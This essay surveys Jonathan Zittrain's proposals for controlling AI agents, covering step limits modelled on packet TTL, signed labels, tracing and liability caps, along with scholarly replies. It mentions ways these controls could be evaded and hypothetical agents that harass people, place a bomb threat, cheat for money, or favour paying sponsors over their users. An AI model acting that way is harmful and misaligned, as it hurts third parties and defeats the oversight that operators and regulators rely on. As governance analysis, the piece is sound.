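# Jonathan Zittrain's case for controlling AI agents now

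## What Zittrain argued in 2024, and why he wanted action early

Jonathan Zittrain teaches law and computer science at Harvard and co-founded its Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet's effects on society. He is best known for defending an internet on which anyone can build without permission, the subject of his 2008 book *The Future of the Internet—And How to Stop It*. He also chaired the Open Internet Advisory Committee at the US Federal Communications Commission, according to the Carnegie Endowment's profile *Jonathan Zittrain*. On 2 July 2024 he published "We Need to Control AI Agents Now" in *The Atlantic*. He argued for making AI agents identifiable and traceable, and for limiting how long they can run, before they spread across the internet.

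An AI agent is an AI system that receives a goal, works out the steps itself and acts on the world through software tools. For example, it can order a pizza with someone's money and have it delivered to their address, whereas a chatbot can only recommend one. In a passage of the article that the Berkman Klein Center reproduced, Zittrain called this change "a crossing of the blood-brain barrier between digital and analog, bits and atoms". The blood-brain barrier keeps most substances in the blood out of the brain. Before agents, there was a similar barrier between a language model and the world, because its words had no effect unless a person acted on them.

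### Three qualities of an agent

Zittrain explained his definition at length in October 2024, when the law professor Kevin Frazier interviewed him for a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja 2024, *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents*). He treats being an agent as a matter of degree and pictures three dials that run from 0 to 11.

One way AI systems differ is in how much of the plan they make for themselves. Someone who tells a computer exactly what to do can answer for the result. But when someone gives a language model a general goal, it returns a series of more specific steps, which the system can feed back to the model as new instructions. The system may then reach the goal by means that nobody had considered. Zittrain calls such systems "autono-mish" because they are only partly autonomous.

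Another dial measures how much a model can do outside the chat window. Once developers connect it to a delivery service or a stockbroker, its text can place an order or a trade. Zittrain said the speed of this change had shocked him, citing the plugins that let ChatGPT use outside services. Operators of critical systems traditionally relied on an air gap, which meant the machine had no internet connection and a person carried data across. Consumer software usually has only a permission box, which people click through to get to what they wanted.

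The remaining dial is whether an agent stops without upkeep or keeps running until something stops it. A service on a monthly subscription ends when the payments end, and the payment record leads back to a customer. But somebody can also pay for ten years of computing in advance, start an agent and walk away. The agent then runs unattended, and its operator, who could stop it, may have forgotten about it. Zittrain thought programs on a blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep jointly) were even harder to stop, since no single owner can switch the ledger off.

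These three qualities can vary independently. A simple script can run unattended for years without planning anything, and a chatbot can write elaborate plans that it never carries out. Zittrain worries about systems that rate high on all three.

### The harms he had in mind

Some of the harm Zittrain described is deliberate. In the Lawfare interview, he imagined someone paying $500 for a bot that poses as hundreds of different people to make another person miserable on any social network or dating service where the victim's name appears. He called this levying a curse. The bot would carry on even if the customer dropped the grudge within a month. He also pointed out that many kinds of wrongdoing used to require expertise, so few people were capable of them, and an expert asked to help might ask what the help was for. A reliable agent without safeguards would remove both obstacles.

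Harm can also come from a badly worded goal. Zittrain cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 thought experiment about a machine that destroys the world to make paperclips. His own, more modest practical point was that listing every limit an agent must respect may take more work than telling it which steps to follow, and a user who has to specify the steps no longer has a reason to use an agent.

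The third harm comes from agents interacting with one another. Developers design a program for the world as it is before that program, and those their competitors are about to release, are in use. Programs that are each sensible on their own may produce absurd results together. This can happen without malice or much intelligence in the software, so Zittrain could illustrate it with events from long before language models.

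### The flash crash and the $23 million book

Zittrain opened his article with the flash crash of 6 May 2010. The Dow Jones index of American shares fell nearly 1,000 points that day but closed only 348 points down, according to MarketWatch's summary, *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). Zittrain attributed the crash to high-frequency trading programs passing contracts back and forth among themselves. These programs buy and sell within fractions of a second.

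The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) jointly investigated the flash crash of 6 May 2010. They released their findings on 30 September 2010, according to the date in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The trade publication FOW quoted the key passage in *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 p.m., high-frequency traders exchanged over 27,000 futures contracts, about 49% of all trading, but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. The regulators called this a "hot potato" effect.

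But their account starts earlier, with a single large seller that Zittrain's summary leaves out. An investment firm wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. In *Crash Cart* (2010), CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton put their value at over $4 billion. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the firm used a program that offered contracts at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. That rule was weak because heavy trading among other programs raises volume, which makes the selling program speed up even though no new buyers have arrived.

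Accounts differ on how much blame the seller deserves. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, objected that the sale was ordinary hedging and made up 1.3% of the day's volume, and less than 9% of the volume during the sale. Chilton saw no single culprit, since bad economic news from Europe had unsettled the markets all day and buyers were already scarce. Zittrain said in the interview that the post-mortems were "somewhat equivocal". Even so, the longer story supports his case better than the short one, because it includes a badly framed instruction as well as a collision between programs, and because the regulators needed nearly five months to reconstruct it, even with detailed trading records of a kind that nobody keeps for the internet as a whole.

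The price of a biology book on Amazon gives a cleaner view of the mechanism. As Zittrain told it in the Lawfare interview, two sellers each had a copy on offer and each let a program set the price. One undercut its rival by 1%. The other charged 30% more than its rival, probably because it had no copy and planned to buy the cheaper one if an order came in. In each round of adjustment the price therefore changes by a factor of

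0.99 × 1.30 = 1.287.

A $20 book costs 20 × 1.287ⁿ dollars after *n* rounds. After 46 rounds that is about $2.2 million, and the 47th takes it past the $2.4 million that Zittrain remembered. Both pricing rules are ordinary, but the price keeps rising because the product of their multipliers is greater than 1. If one seller undercuts by 1%, any markup above roughly 1.01% by the other will have this effect.

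Michael Eisen, the biologist who discovered the spiral, recorded somewhat different numbers at the time. In a post that survives on a mailing list as *Algorithmic traders gone wild* (2011), he gave the factors as 0.9983 and 1.270589, so the price rose by about 26.8% a round. The copies were new, though Zittrain recalled a used one. On the first day they cost $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95, figures that Nanopolitan's *Internet Meme of the Day* (2011) also quotes. The higher price peaked at $23,698,655.93, almost ten times what Zittrain remembered. Ten daily rounds at Eisen's factors raise the higher first-day price to that peak. Then somebody noticed, and the next day one seller's price was $106.23. Eisen observed that neither program had a "built-in sanity check".

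Zittrain's slips of memory don't affect the argument. More importantly, the episode hurt nobody, as far as Eisen could tell, and ended as soon as a person looked. It shows how easily two reasonable rules can produce a runaway result. Whether such results will be harmful depends on what the programs control and how soon someone looks.

### The Morris worm and Air Canada

In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. Zittrain told Frazier that it was easy enough to deal with once people understood what was happening, because the network was small and experts ran its machines. The 1991 appeals court ruling that upheld Morris's conviction, *United States v. Morris*, suggests it was harder to contain. Morris had designed the worm to check whether a computer already held a copy and, if so, usually not to copy itself again.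 To defeat false replies, he had it copy itself anyway every seventh time. He also expected each copy to die when its computer shut down, which typically happened every week or two. But he underestimated how often the worm would check computers, and it spread far faster than he had intended. When he and a friend sent out instructions for killing it, the clogged network delayed the message until it was too late to help. This is the most instructive of the precedents for anyone who hopes to contain agents with built-in limits, because Morris meant no damage and set limits in advance, but they failed because he got a number wrong.

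The Air Canada case concerned who is responsible for what a chatbot says. In November 2022 the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy ruled that out. In February 2024 the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate him, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had only talked, so it was hardly an agent in Zittrain's sense. It was also on Air Canada's own website, so the tribunal knew which company was responsible and could apply an existing legal rule. Future cases may be harder, because a tribunal would have nobody to summon if an agent were unlabelled and ran on rented computers.

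### Why act before the damage

Zittrain likes to say that new technologies have two phases: "too early to tell" and "too late to do anything about it". His argument in the Lawfare interview for stepping in during the first phase comes to this:

1. While a technology is new, nobody can say with confidence which harms it will cause. By the time the harms are clear, the technology is everywhere and hard to change.
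2. Many of the harms from agents will fall between organisations, firms and marketplaces. No single party bears the cost, so no single party has reason to prevent it.
3. Marking agents as people put them into service is much easier than finding and identifying them afterwards.
4. So society should settle how agents identify themselves now, even though the evidence of harm is still thin.

He thinks the second premise explains why earlier warnings changed so little. He told Frazier that people learned something from the worm and the flash crash, but "nobody owned putting the lesson into practice".

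Zittrain supports the argument with two comparisons. The first is to asbestos, a useful material that builders put inside walls. When its dangers became known, the people who lived there had no idea where it was. Machine learning models are likewise hidden from customers in the middle of a service, and there is no inventory of where they are, who installed them or why. Zittrain calls the underlying condition intellectual debt, by comparison with technical debt. Programmers build up technical debt when they patch a system so often that nobody remembers how it was meant to work, and someone eventually has to deal with the consequences of the shortcuts. Intellectual debt builds up when people rely on a working system without knowing what it will do.

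The comparison to space junk adds the idea of a problem that makes itself worse. Pieces of debris collide and make more debris, until there may be so much in low orbit that leaving the planet becomes difficult. No one is responsible for cleaning it up, though the US military tracks the larger pieces. This comparison is the looser of the two, because nobody can switch off debris, whereas an agent needs a running computer that somebody pays for and stops when that computer is cut off. The comparison fits an agent whose bill has been paid years ahead, or one that can spread to new machines, but it poorly fits an agent inside a company's customer service department.

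The argument depends most on the third premise. Weak evidence of harm is enough to justify early marking if marking costs little, but if the first standards turn out to be expensive or badly chosen, the lack of clear evidence becomes a reason to wait.

### A defender of the open internet asks for limits

This is in tension with Zittrain's earlier views, which The Rumpus' *Conversations About the Internet #3* (2009) summarises. He praised "generative" technology, such as the personal computer, which people can use in ways its makers never planned. He warned against "tethered" devices, such as the iPhone and the Kindle, which their makers can control remotely. On the generative internet, anything not expressly forbidden was allowed. He compared this to a cocktail olive, with the large green part as what was permitted and the tiny red pimento in the middle as what was prohibited.

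Zittrain still thinks that this was a pretty good bargain for a free society. In the Lawfare interview, he first answers the apparent contradiction by pointing out that he had acknowledged the security problems of openness in the book and asked for some "wise restraints or standards" against the worst abuses. Since then, in his view, it has become possible for the rules by which machines make decisions to evolve with nobody overseeing them. His remedies also would not require anyone to get permission. He models them on technical standards that the internet already uses, and on number plates, which let the authorities find a driver without revealing the driver's identity to every passer-by.

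By January 2025 Zittrain was less sure that his long-standing preference for openness over control applied to AI. In an interview in the Berkman Klein Center's *Possibilities & Perils in the Digital Space* (2025), he said that the picture "could be murkier with AI". He thought that advanced AI would deepen existing inequalities of power if only governments or a few companies had it, but that people would misuse it, on purpose or by accident, if everyone did. He offered no formula for choosing between openness and control, but he opposed regulating computer chips and data centres, a popular form of control that his longtime colleague Lawrence Lessig supports. Zittrain expected such regulation to fail as other ways of training models appeared, and to expand government surveillance if it succeeded. It also would not address the harm that people can do with models that already exist.

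### What he has said since

The same Berkman Klein Center interview shows that he wants agents to exist. A bot that compares prices everywhere could force Amazon to work harder for its customers, and another could search for jobs and report on the employers. He hoped for agents loyal to what people "want to want", which could help them resist temptation. For regulation, he suggested starting with a light legal duty to keep an inventory of what companies are deploying. He was also interested in having lawmakers write rules in advance that take effect only if a specified event occurs, as a compromise between acting too early and too late.

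In a July 2025 conversation with the computer scientist Aleksander Mądry (introduced in the Berkman Klein Center's *AI Agents and Trust*, 2025), Zittrain asked what agents owe to the people they talk to and to "society at large". The first question goes back to his work with the legal scholar Jack Balkin on online services that would have a legal duty of loyalty to their users. A duty of loyalty to users doesn't cover the second question, because an agent could serve its user faithfully and still harass a stranger.

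In 2026 he turned to the design of standards. Participants at a February workshop he helped organise, *Towards an Internet Ecosystem for Sane Autonomous Agents* (2026), considered whether rules for identifying agents could come from industry, regulation or the kind of collaboration that produced the internet's protocols. At a second workshop in March, *Building the Infrastructure of the Agentic Age* (2026), participants discussed number plates for agents, how much anonymity to allow, and how tethered an agent should be to its human creator. In the 2008 book he warned about tethers between devices and their manufacturers, whereas this one would connect an agent to the person behind it. The organisers compared the moment with the design of the open internet 25 years earlier, so in their view it was still early enough to act.

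His comments on regulation have grown firmer. He told Harvard Magazine, in *Harvard Law Professor Explains the AI Battle Between Tech and Government*, that software makers do not bear the full cost of insecure software, and that governments normally step in to correct such market failures. He doubted that AI companies could escape liability as social media platforms had, by arguing that the content came from someone else, because a model's output originates with the company. The Berkman Klein Center's April 2026 notice of the interview highlights his prediction that AI companies will instead argue that full responsibility would make the models too expensive to run.

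Zittrain remains agnostic about how fast AI will progress. In October 2026, the Harvard Gazette asked him about AI systems that design their own successors (Mulcahy 2026, *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?*). He replied that anyone with a firm timetable struck him as "deluded or selling something". In one route he described, an agent that learns to act in the world and judge its own results might produce a better model, which could then build the next one.

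## How labels, tracing and time limits for agents would work

Zittrain only outlined his remedies to Frazier. Engineers and researchers have since worked out many of the details, and have made much more progress on labels than on time limits.

### Time limits

The internet passes data from router to router in units called packets. Each router decides only where to send a packet next, so two routers with conflicting directions could pass one back and forth forever. To prevent this, every packet carries a counter called its time to live (TTL). The RFC Editor's *Internet Protocol* (1981), the standard that defines packets, gives the counter 8 bits, so its highest value is 2⁸ − 1 = 255. Zittrain said packets expire after "256 hops or whatever", which is one too many. The counter was meant to measure seconds, but every router must lower it by at least one, however fast the router works, so in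 practice it limits how many routers a packet can pass through.

Suppose a computer sends a packet with a TTL of 64, a common starting value according to Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Time to Live*. That is ample, since messages crossing the United States typically passed through 15 to 20 routers when engineers wrote that guidance. Three routers forward the packet normally, lowering the counter to 61. Router A then lowers it to 60 and sends the packet to router B, whose faulty table lists A as the way to the destination. B lowers the counter to 59 and sends the packet back. Each further round trip lowers the counter by two, so after 30 round trips in total the packet reaches A with a counter of 1. A lowers it to 0, discards the packet and notifies the sender, as the router rules in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Time to Live (TTL)* require. B's table is still wrong, but routers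 handle each packet caught in the loop at most 64 times.

Zittrain wanted agents to stop after a certain number of steps until a person revived them. In practice, the operator would start an agent with an allowance of steps, and the software running it would subtract one for each call to a model or a tool. At zero, the agent would pause and alert someone, who could review what it had done and decide whether to renew the allowance. Some kinds of agent could have larger allowances than others. Zittrain also wanted other parties to see the allowance, so that people running a service might question what an agent with a million steps left was doing.

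The analogy is weakest on enforcement. A packet travels through routers that belong to other people, who all have their own reasons to drop stray traffic, whereas an agent runs on a computer that its operator owns or rents. A website's owner can see only the requests that reach the site and cannot check how many steps the agent has taken elsewhere. An operator who wants the agent to keep running can delete the counter or write a script that resets it whenever it runs out.

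For many agents, someone other than the operator could track how long the agent has run. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, point out that companies offering agents as a service can already see their inputs and outputs. These companies could log each agent's running time and computing use, and limit its lifetime accordingly. Cloud providers could look for very large deployments by customers who run their own agents. This would still miss a person running a downloaded model at home, and a user whose agent has expired can start another with the same instructions and memory. But Zittrain worried most about forgotten agents. Their operators have no reason to remove a time limit, so a default limit in widely used software would stop many of them.

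Choosing how many steps to allow is hard because an agent's steps, unlike a packet's hops, differ widely in their effects. One step may read a web page and the next may empty a bank account. The price spiral on Amazon ran at one round a day, so a limit of 1,000 steps would not have stopped it in time, but a limit of one week would have.

Agents can also start other agents. Suppose an agent with an allowance of 1,000 steps starts ten helpers. If each helper gets a fresh allowance, the total rises to 11,000 steps, and if each helper then starts ten more, it rises to 111,000. Only a shared allowance limits the total, keeping it at 1,000 however many helpers there are, because the first agent can only divide up the steps it has left. Sharing an allowance requires a reliable record of which agent started which, but Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no method existed for telling when an agent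 had created another.

Credentials that expire work more like TTL. A credential is a digital proof, usually cryptographic, of who an agent acts for and what it may do. If it lasts an hour, the service that receives it can reject the agent after that, whatever the agent's host does. According to *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of standards for agents, short-lived credentials for running programs are ready for production use. A careful organisation will also restrict each credential to the current task and prevent the agent from passing it on. But the agent keeps running after its credential expires, and it can still use any service that doesn't require one. The organisation must also decide what happens when an agent is still running after the session in which a person authorised it. Renewing the credential automatically would bring back the problem that expiry was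 meant to solve.

### Labels

Zittrain proposed an easy "wrapper" around a packet of data or an instruction. It would show that an agent had sent the message or was about to receive it, and would give a way to reach the process or person behind it. He meant it to complement the idea of identifying agents where they run, which he credited to Alan Chan and to Helen Toner, a researcher and former OpenAI board member. Labelling the server this way would let an observer tell that it was running a particular copy of ChatGPT, and what that copy was doing, but it only helps an investigator who already knows which server to examine. Zittrain wanted to label the traffic as well because so many of the harms he feared happen over the network, where the recipient may have no other information about the sender.

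A label could include much more than the word "agent". Chan and colleagues set out three design choices: which outputs carry an identifier, who can see it, and whether it points to a particular agent or only shows that an agent was involved. The identifier might be a watermark on a picture or an extra line of text in a request to a service. It could also link to an "agent card" listing the agent's goals, its permissions, the results of safety tests and the people responsible for it. If a regulator received complaints about a financial scam, it could use the identifier on the transactions to find the card and ask the company running the agent to investigate or shut the agent down. The drawback is privacy, because records about agents reveal more about a person as agents take over more of that person's activities.

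The most developed label for the web is much simpler. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, has a working group called Web Bot Auth. Its draft protocol, by Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, works as follows:

1. The agent's provider creates a pair of matching cryptographic keys. It keeps one secret and publishes the other at a web address.
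2. When the agent sends a request to a website, its software uses the secret key to sign at least the website's name and the address of the published key. It adds the time of signing and an expiry time.
3. The website fetches the published key, or uses a copy it has saved, and checks that the signature matches and has not expired.
4. If the check succeeds, the website can attribute the request to that address. It then decides for itself whether to admit, slow down or block the agent.

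Signed requests improve on the usual ways of identifying an agent. Any program can copy another program's stated name, and the network address of a rented cloud computer may reveal little about the renter. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours, because someone who intercepts a signed request may be able to reuse its signature on the same website until then. The expiry applies only to the signature, and the agent can keep making new ones. An agent may sign additional information, so a developer could include Zittrain's step allowance, but the website would have to trust the number.

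The protocol covers only web requests, not an agent's phone calls, and routers do not read the label. It is therefore narrower than a wrapper on every packet, but far easier to adopt because it needs no change to the underlying network. Meunier (2025) announced two early drafts to the IETF's web protocol group in May 2025, along with a live demonstration. The September 2026 version is still a draft, intended to become a standard, but some websites and agents already use the protocol.

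The obvious objection is that bad actors will not label themselves. Internet engineers have joked about this problem since 1 April 2003, when *The Security Flag in the IPv4 Header* (Bellovin, 2003) proposed an "evil bit". The bit would be 0 in harmless packets and 1 in attacks, so that firewalls could drop the attacks. As Bellovin noted, the scheme depended on attackers setting the bit correctly.

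An agent label is more sensible than that because it doesn't require anyone to admit bad intentions. An honest company may want websites to recognise its agents, and a signature stops others from impersonating them. Dishonest operators could leave the label off, but Zittrain argued that if most agents come from large platforms and carry labels, an unlabelled one becomes a "focal point of skepticism" for others as well as the authorities. For example, a pizza restaurant that receives an anonymous order for a thousand pizzas can ask who is placing it.

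Meunier and Major reject the inference behind that reply. Most web requests carry no signature, because people do not sign theirs, so a website learns nothing about the sender from a missing signature. Suppose a website receives 1,000 requests, 900 from people and 100 from agents, and 90 of the agents' requests are labelled. Agents send 10% of all the requests but only 10 of the 910 unlabelled ones, or about 1.1%, so a missing label makes it *less* likely that a request came from an agent. Unlike a car without a number plate, which is still visibly a car, an unlabelled agent can pass for a person. In the pizza example, the restaurant's reason to ask is the size of the order.

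Zittrain's reply works much better in channels reserved for agents, where a missing label does stand out. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) discuss such channels in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. A service could make its channel attractive by allowing more requests or responding faster. It could also close the channel during an outbreak of malicious software that spreads between agents, while people kept using the ordinary website. But agents are learning to use websites made for people, and the better they get at it, the less they need a separate channel.

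### Tracing an agent to its operator

A label is of limited use to a victim unless it can be traced to somebody responsible. Zittrain's model was the number plate, which can be traced to a driver without revealing the driver's name to everyone. He thought agents could also have "layers of indirection" between the label and a person.

In the underlying process, which Chan and colleagues call identity binding, someone verifies the identity of a person or company and then links it to an agent or its actions. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only when a legal case required it, much as internet providers give customer details to criminal investigators. Zittrain imagined a bot that harasses someone on every dating service they join. In that case, a dating service would record the label on the bot's messages, the victim would complain, and a court could order the intermediary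 to name the operator without revealing the name to the service's other users.

Web Bot Auth supplies only the first part of that trail. A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at a certain address signed the request. If the address belongs to a well-known AI company, the website can reasonably hold that company responsible for the traffic. The signature does not show which customer instructed the agent, or whether the customer authorised what it did. Meunier and Major deliberately leave user authentication out of the protocol, and they advise against tying a key to an individual because websites could use it to track that person. An investigator would need the company's account records to identify the customer. A dishonest operator can also publish a key at a new address, use it for a while and then abandon it. Drivers cannot do the same with licence plates because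 a registry issues them, but the protocol has no such registry. A law would have to make registration compulsory.

Actions are harder to trace when one agent passes work to another. Otsuka and colleagues say that in a sound system, every handover must narrow what the next agent may do. This applies the idea of the shared step allowance to permissions. OAuth, the standard that lets people log in to one service with an account from another, can record a single handover from a person to an agent. The survey found no standard in use for verifying a longer chain. Many organisations could not trace even a short one, since 45.6% run their agents on shared keys, which makes it hard to tell afterwards which agent did what.

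The strongest reason for caution about tracing is that anonymity protects innocent people as well as wrongdoers. In the 2025 paper, Chan and colleagues warn that losing it could expose people to threats and discourage whistleblowers, citing Zittrain's own 2006 work among other sources. They conclude that some uses of agents should not involve identity binding. An intermediary that holds people's names reduces the danger but becomes a target, because a single break-in could reveal them all.

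### A cap on liability

To persuade operators to label their agents, Zittrain suggested capping the damages a company would owe if its labeled agent caused harm. The cap would apply whatever the rules on liability turned out to be.

Suppose an agent causes harm of *H*, the cap is *C*, and a label guarantees that the victim can find the operator. With a label, the operator pays *H* or *C*, whichever is smaller. Without one, it pays *H* but only if somebody traces the agent, which happens with probability *p*. For $10 million of harm and a cap of $1 million, labelling is cheaper if

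1 million < *p* × 10 million,

that is, if *p* is above 10%. A large platform that investigators would find anyway has every reason to accept the offer. An anonymous operator with a 2% chance of discovery expects to pay $200,000 without a label, and has none. For harm below the cap, the cap offers no advantage to anyone. So it appeals most to companies that are easy to find and could do a great deal of damage, and it weakens their incentive to prevent the very worst outcomes.

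Zittrain did not say who would bear the other $9 million. He spoke of a cap for each "player" that contributes to an agent, so a victim might recover more by suing several companies. Any remaining loss would stay with the victim unless the law assigned it to an insurer or a public fund. Zittrain has since predicted that AI companies will ask for relief from full responsibility because of the cost. A cap would give them part of that relief, but they would have to accept traceability in return. Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents, so for now a cap would have to modify general rules such as those on negligence.

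### Loyalty to the principal

In the interview Zittrain added a remedy based on what an agent owes its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. In law, a human agent must put the principal's lawful interests ahead of their own. For example, someone who picks investments for a client's pension should not choose them for the commission. Zittrain expects many AI agents to be free, so their makers will need another source of income, and an agent that sounds like a friend could steer its user towards whoever pays. He wants a legal duty that rules this out, and says that what such agents owe their principals is "utterly understudied".

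Such a duty would be hard to check from outside, since a recommendation that earns the maker a commission may also be a good one. Certification is a possible answer, but it has a poor record online. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that sold privacy seals to websites, often without checking their policies. One study found that sites with the seal were less trustworthy than sites without it.

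### Agent identity at NIST and the IETF

Official work in the United States is at an early stage. According to Otsuka and colleagues, a cybersecurity centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had published a concept paper on agent identity by April 2026. The paper named five focus areas but gave no instructions for building anything. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February. There was no federal law on AI identity.

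The IETF is further along, though its progress is uneven. Besides Web Bot Auth, it has a working group on the identity of running programs, and companies can already use the group's methods to confirm that a request comes from a trusted program. These methods cannot show what the program will do next, which matters more for agents than for ordinary software because an agent may respond differently to the same input. A more ambitious draft, AIMS, combines existing standards into a design that covers an agent's whole life cycle, but its security sections were unfinished in April.

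Companies have built their own protocols for connecting agents, such as Google's Agent2Agent. It lets agents from different suppliers find and communicate with one another, and the Linux Foundation now hosts it, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Internet Was Built for Human Agency*. Otsuka and colleagues found that Agent2Agent protects messages against tampering but leaves decisions about identity and permission to other protocols.

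## Who would do more, who would do less, and who fears gatekeepers

While engineers were drafting these standards, legal scholars were arguing about whether AI agents need new rules, and some took Zittrain's article as a starting point. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, lists it among recent contributions to a literature on artificial agents that goes back more than thirty years, and cites it again for the idea of labels. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, treat it as an example of misplaced fear and try to refute it.

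### A direct rebuttal

Deven Desai, who teaches business law at Georgia Tech, and Mark Riedl, a computer scientist there, object mainly that Zittrain overlooks the checks an agent must pass before it can act. Agents often act through application programming interfaces (APIs), which are set formats for one program to make requests of another. A shop's API might require a product number, an address, card details and a credential, and the shop decides which requests to accept.

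Desai and Riedl apply this to a version of the Amazon book story. A historian called Marla asks an agent to buy anything it can find on an obscure theory of evolution, and forgets to set a maximum price. The agent orders a book that two pricing programs have pushed up to $24 million. The price exceeds Marla's credit limit, so her card company declines the payment and the agent reports the failure. For smaller mistakes, Marla can set spending alerts or ask her bank to reverse the charge. Shops can also turn away a company's agents if they cause too many returns.

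Desai and Riedl take up a second scenario from the *Atlantic* article, in which a student asks an agent for help coping with a boring class and the agent calls in a bomb threat. They reply that developers now train most commercial models to refuse such plans. A user who got around the training would still need a service that makes phone calls, and the common ones require an account. They think anyone who can program could already carry out most of these schemes.

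This reply works best for purchases. A credit limit caps what Marla can lose, but banks and shops built these checks to protect themselves and their customers, not people like the victim of Zittrain's $500 harassment bot. Desai and Riedl also concede that some agents need no special interface. An agent that controls the mouse and keyboard can use any website a person can, and OpenClaw, a popular agent that people run on their own computers, can carry out any command its user could type.

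Desai and Riedl are closer to Zittrain on remedies than on the danger. They accept versions of two of his remedies, but would rely mainly on good engineering practice to bring them about. In a footnote they doubt his number plates, since bad actors would ignore the requirement and lawmakers might never pass it. Yet they want developers to train agents to disclose what they are, so that a hotel or restaurant can decide whether to deal with them. They also want agents to be loyal. In their example, an agent buys a record player for $350 when another shop has the same model for $300, because the more expensive shop pays the agent's maker a commission. The buyer set a limit of $450 and may never notice.

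### Registration, legal identity or a ban

Kolt starts from the same law, the rules that apply when one person acts for another, but ends up much closer to Zittrain. People control human agents with incentives, monitoring and penalties, and Kolt doubts that any of these will transfer easily to AI agents. Bonuses and prison sentences do not by default influence an AI agent, and it may work too fast for anyone to monitor. Many of its failures will come from incompetence, which incentives do not fix.

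He also points out that applying the old rules directly could let operators escape liability by neglecting to supervise their agents. The less control a principal has over an agent, the less likely a court is to hold the principal liable for what the agent does. Kolt would instead look at who was best able to prevent the harm and who has the means to pay for it. He wants agent identifiers, activity logs and outside audits, and he urges policymakers to act soon, while the technology is young. Desai and Riedl complain that such proposals give engineers nothing specific to build.

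Gillian Hadfield, a professor of law and economics, is more specific. On the day Lawfare released Zittrain's interview, Hadfield (2024), in *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents*, pointed out that workers must show identification and companies must register a name, an address and someone who can be sued. An AI agent can start trading without any of this. She sees two problems with simply suing whoever set it going:

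- **Finding the operator costs money.** The operator may have left no contact details, and when a rule is expensive to enforce, people enforce it less often and it deters less.
- **Courts may let the operator off.** They generally hold people responsible for what they should have foreseen. Someone who told an agent to make a million dollars may have had no way of anticipating how it would cheat.

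Hadfield therefore wants agents that do business online to be registered, and anyone dealing with one to check its registration, as banks check a company's before opening an account. The law could then require a named person or business to answer for each agent. It might also let people sue the agent itself, which would need enough assets of its own to pay damages. Even before that, she wants governments to register the most powerful AI models, because only their developers know how close such agents are.

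The second problem she raises is a gap in Zittrain's plan, since a label can lead a victim to an operator whom the court then excuses because they could not have foreseen the harm. A rule making the registered person liable even for unforeseeable harm would close that gap. But registration has the same weakness as labels, because a shop can only ask for proof of an agent's registration if it knows that the customer is an agent.

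Registration also requires a decision about what counts as one agent. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, illustrate the difficulty with a story set in 2030. A man lets an AI assistant speed up his home internet. It makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out cheap open-source agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later the FBI comes to his door because his home has been using a defence contractor's network. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the agent that approved the connection.

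Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification ties each action to a person, which is the purpose of Zittrain's labels and tracing. "Thick" identification tells one AI agent from another by finding units that last and pursue consistent goals. They think the law will need both, because agents make many decisions that no person reviews. Punishing the owner will not always change what the agent does, so the law must also be able to penalize the agent, which requires identifying it.

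Their solution is the "A-corp", a company that people own and AI agents run. It works like this:

1. The company can own property, make contracts and be sued. Its human owners must be identifiable.
2. The owners give a digital certificate to an AI manager. An action counts as the company's only if it carries the certificate, and the manager can pass limited permissions to other agents.
3. Whatever an agent's goal is, it needs money and computing power to pursue it, and the company holds these. The manager therefore has reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals.
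4. Companies that choose badly lose their resources and fail. Those that survive act consistently, and they avoid breaking the law because damages would use up what they need.

The first two steps could work with today's technology, since they amount to a company register plus credentials. The other two are a prediction about how AI managers will behave. Kolt gives a reason to worry about that prediction: an agent that values its own assets may put them ahead of its principal's interests, the conflict that agency law exists to prevent. Arbel and colleagues answer that the agents need not value money for its own sake, but an agent that wants money only as a means can still take it from its principal. The certificate is also better suited to contracts than to injuries, because a bank can refuse a loan application that lacks one, but a bot doesn't need one to harass someone. Arbel and colleagues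 expect that voluntary adoption will not be enough and that the law will have to make A-corps compulsory.

Shruti Rajagopalan uses history to argue against legal personhood for AI agents, in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). The law has treated some non-humans as legal persons for two thousand years, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers. In every case it worked through human officeholders whom the authorities could find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent may have no such officeholder, and legal status would not supply one, so she thinks the real problem is enforcement. A-corps partly meet this objection because they must have human owners, but an ownerless agent that people could sue in its own name would not.

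The most restrictive proposal is to leave some agents unbuilt. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) sort AI systems into five levels, each giving the model more control than the last. At the lowest, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. Over the next three levels, the model chooses between paths that a programmer wrote, then which tools to use and how, then whether to continue and what to do next. At the top, it writes and runs new code. The same flaw does more damage at higher levels. An inaccurate model may pick the wrong tool at a middle level, while at the top nothing limits how far the results can stray from what anyone wanted. Mitchell and colleagues accept that more autonomous agents are more helpful, but think agents under partial human control offer a better balance.

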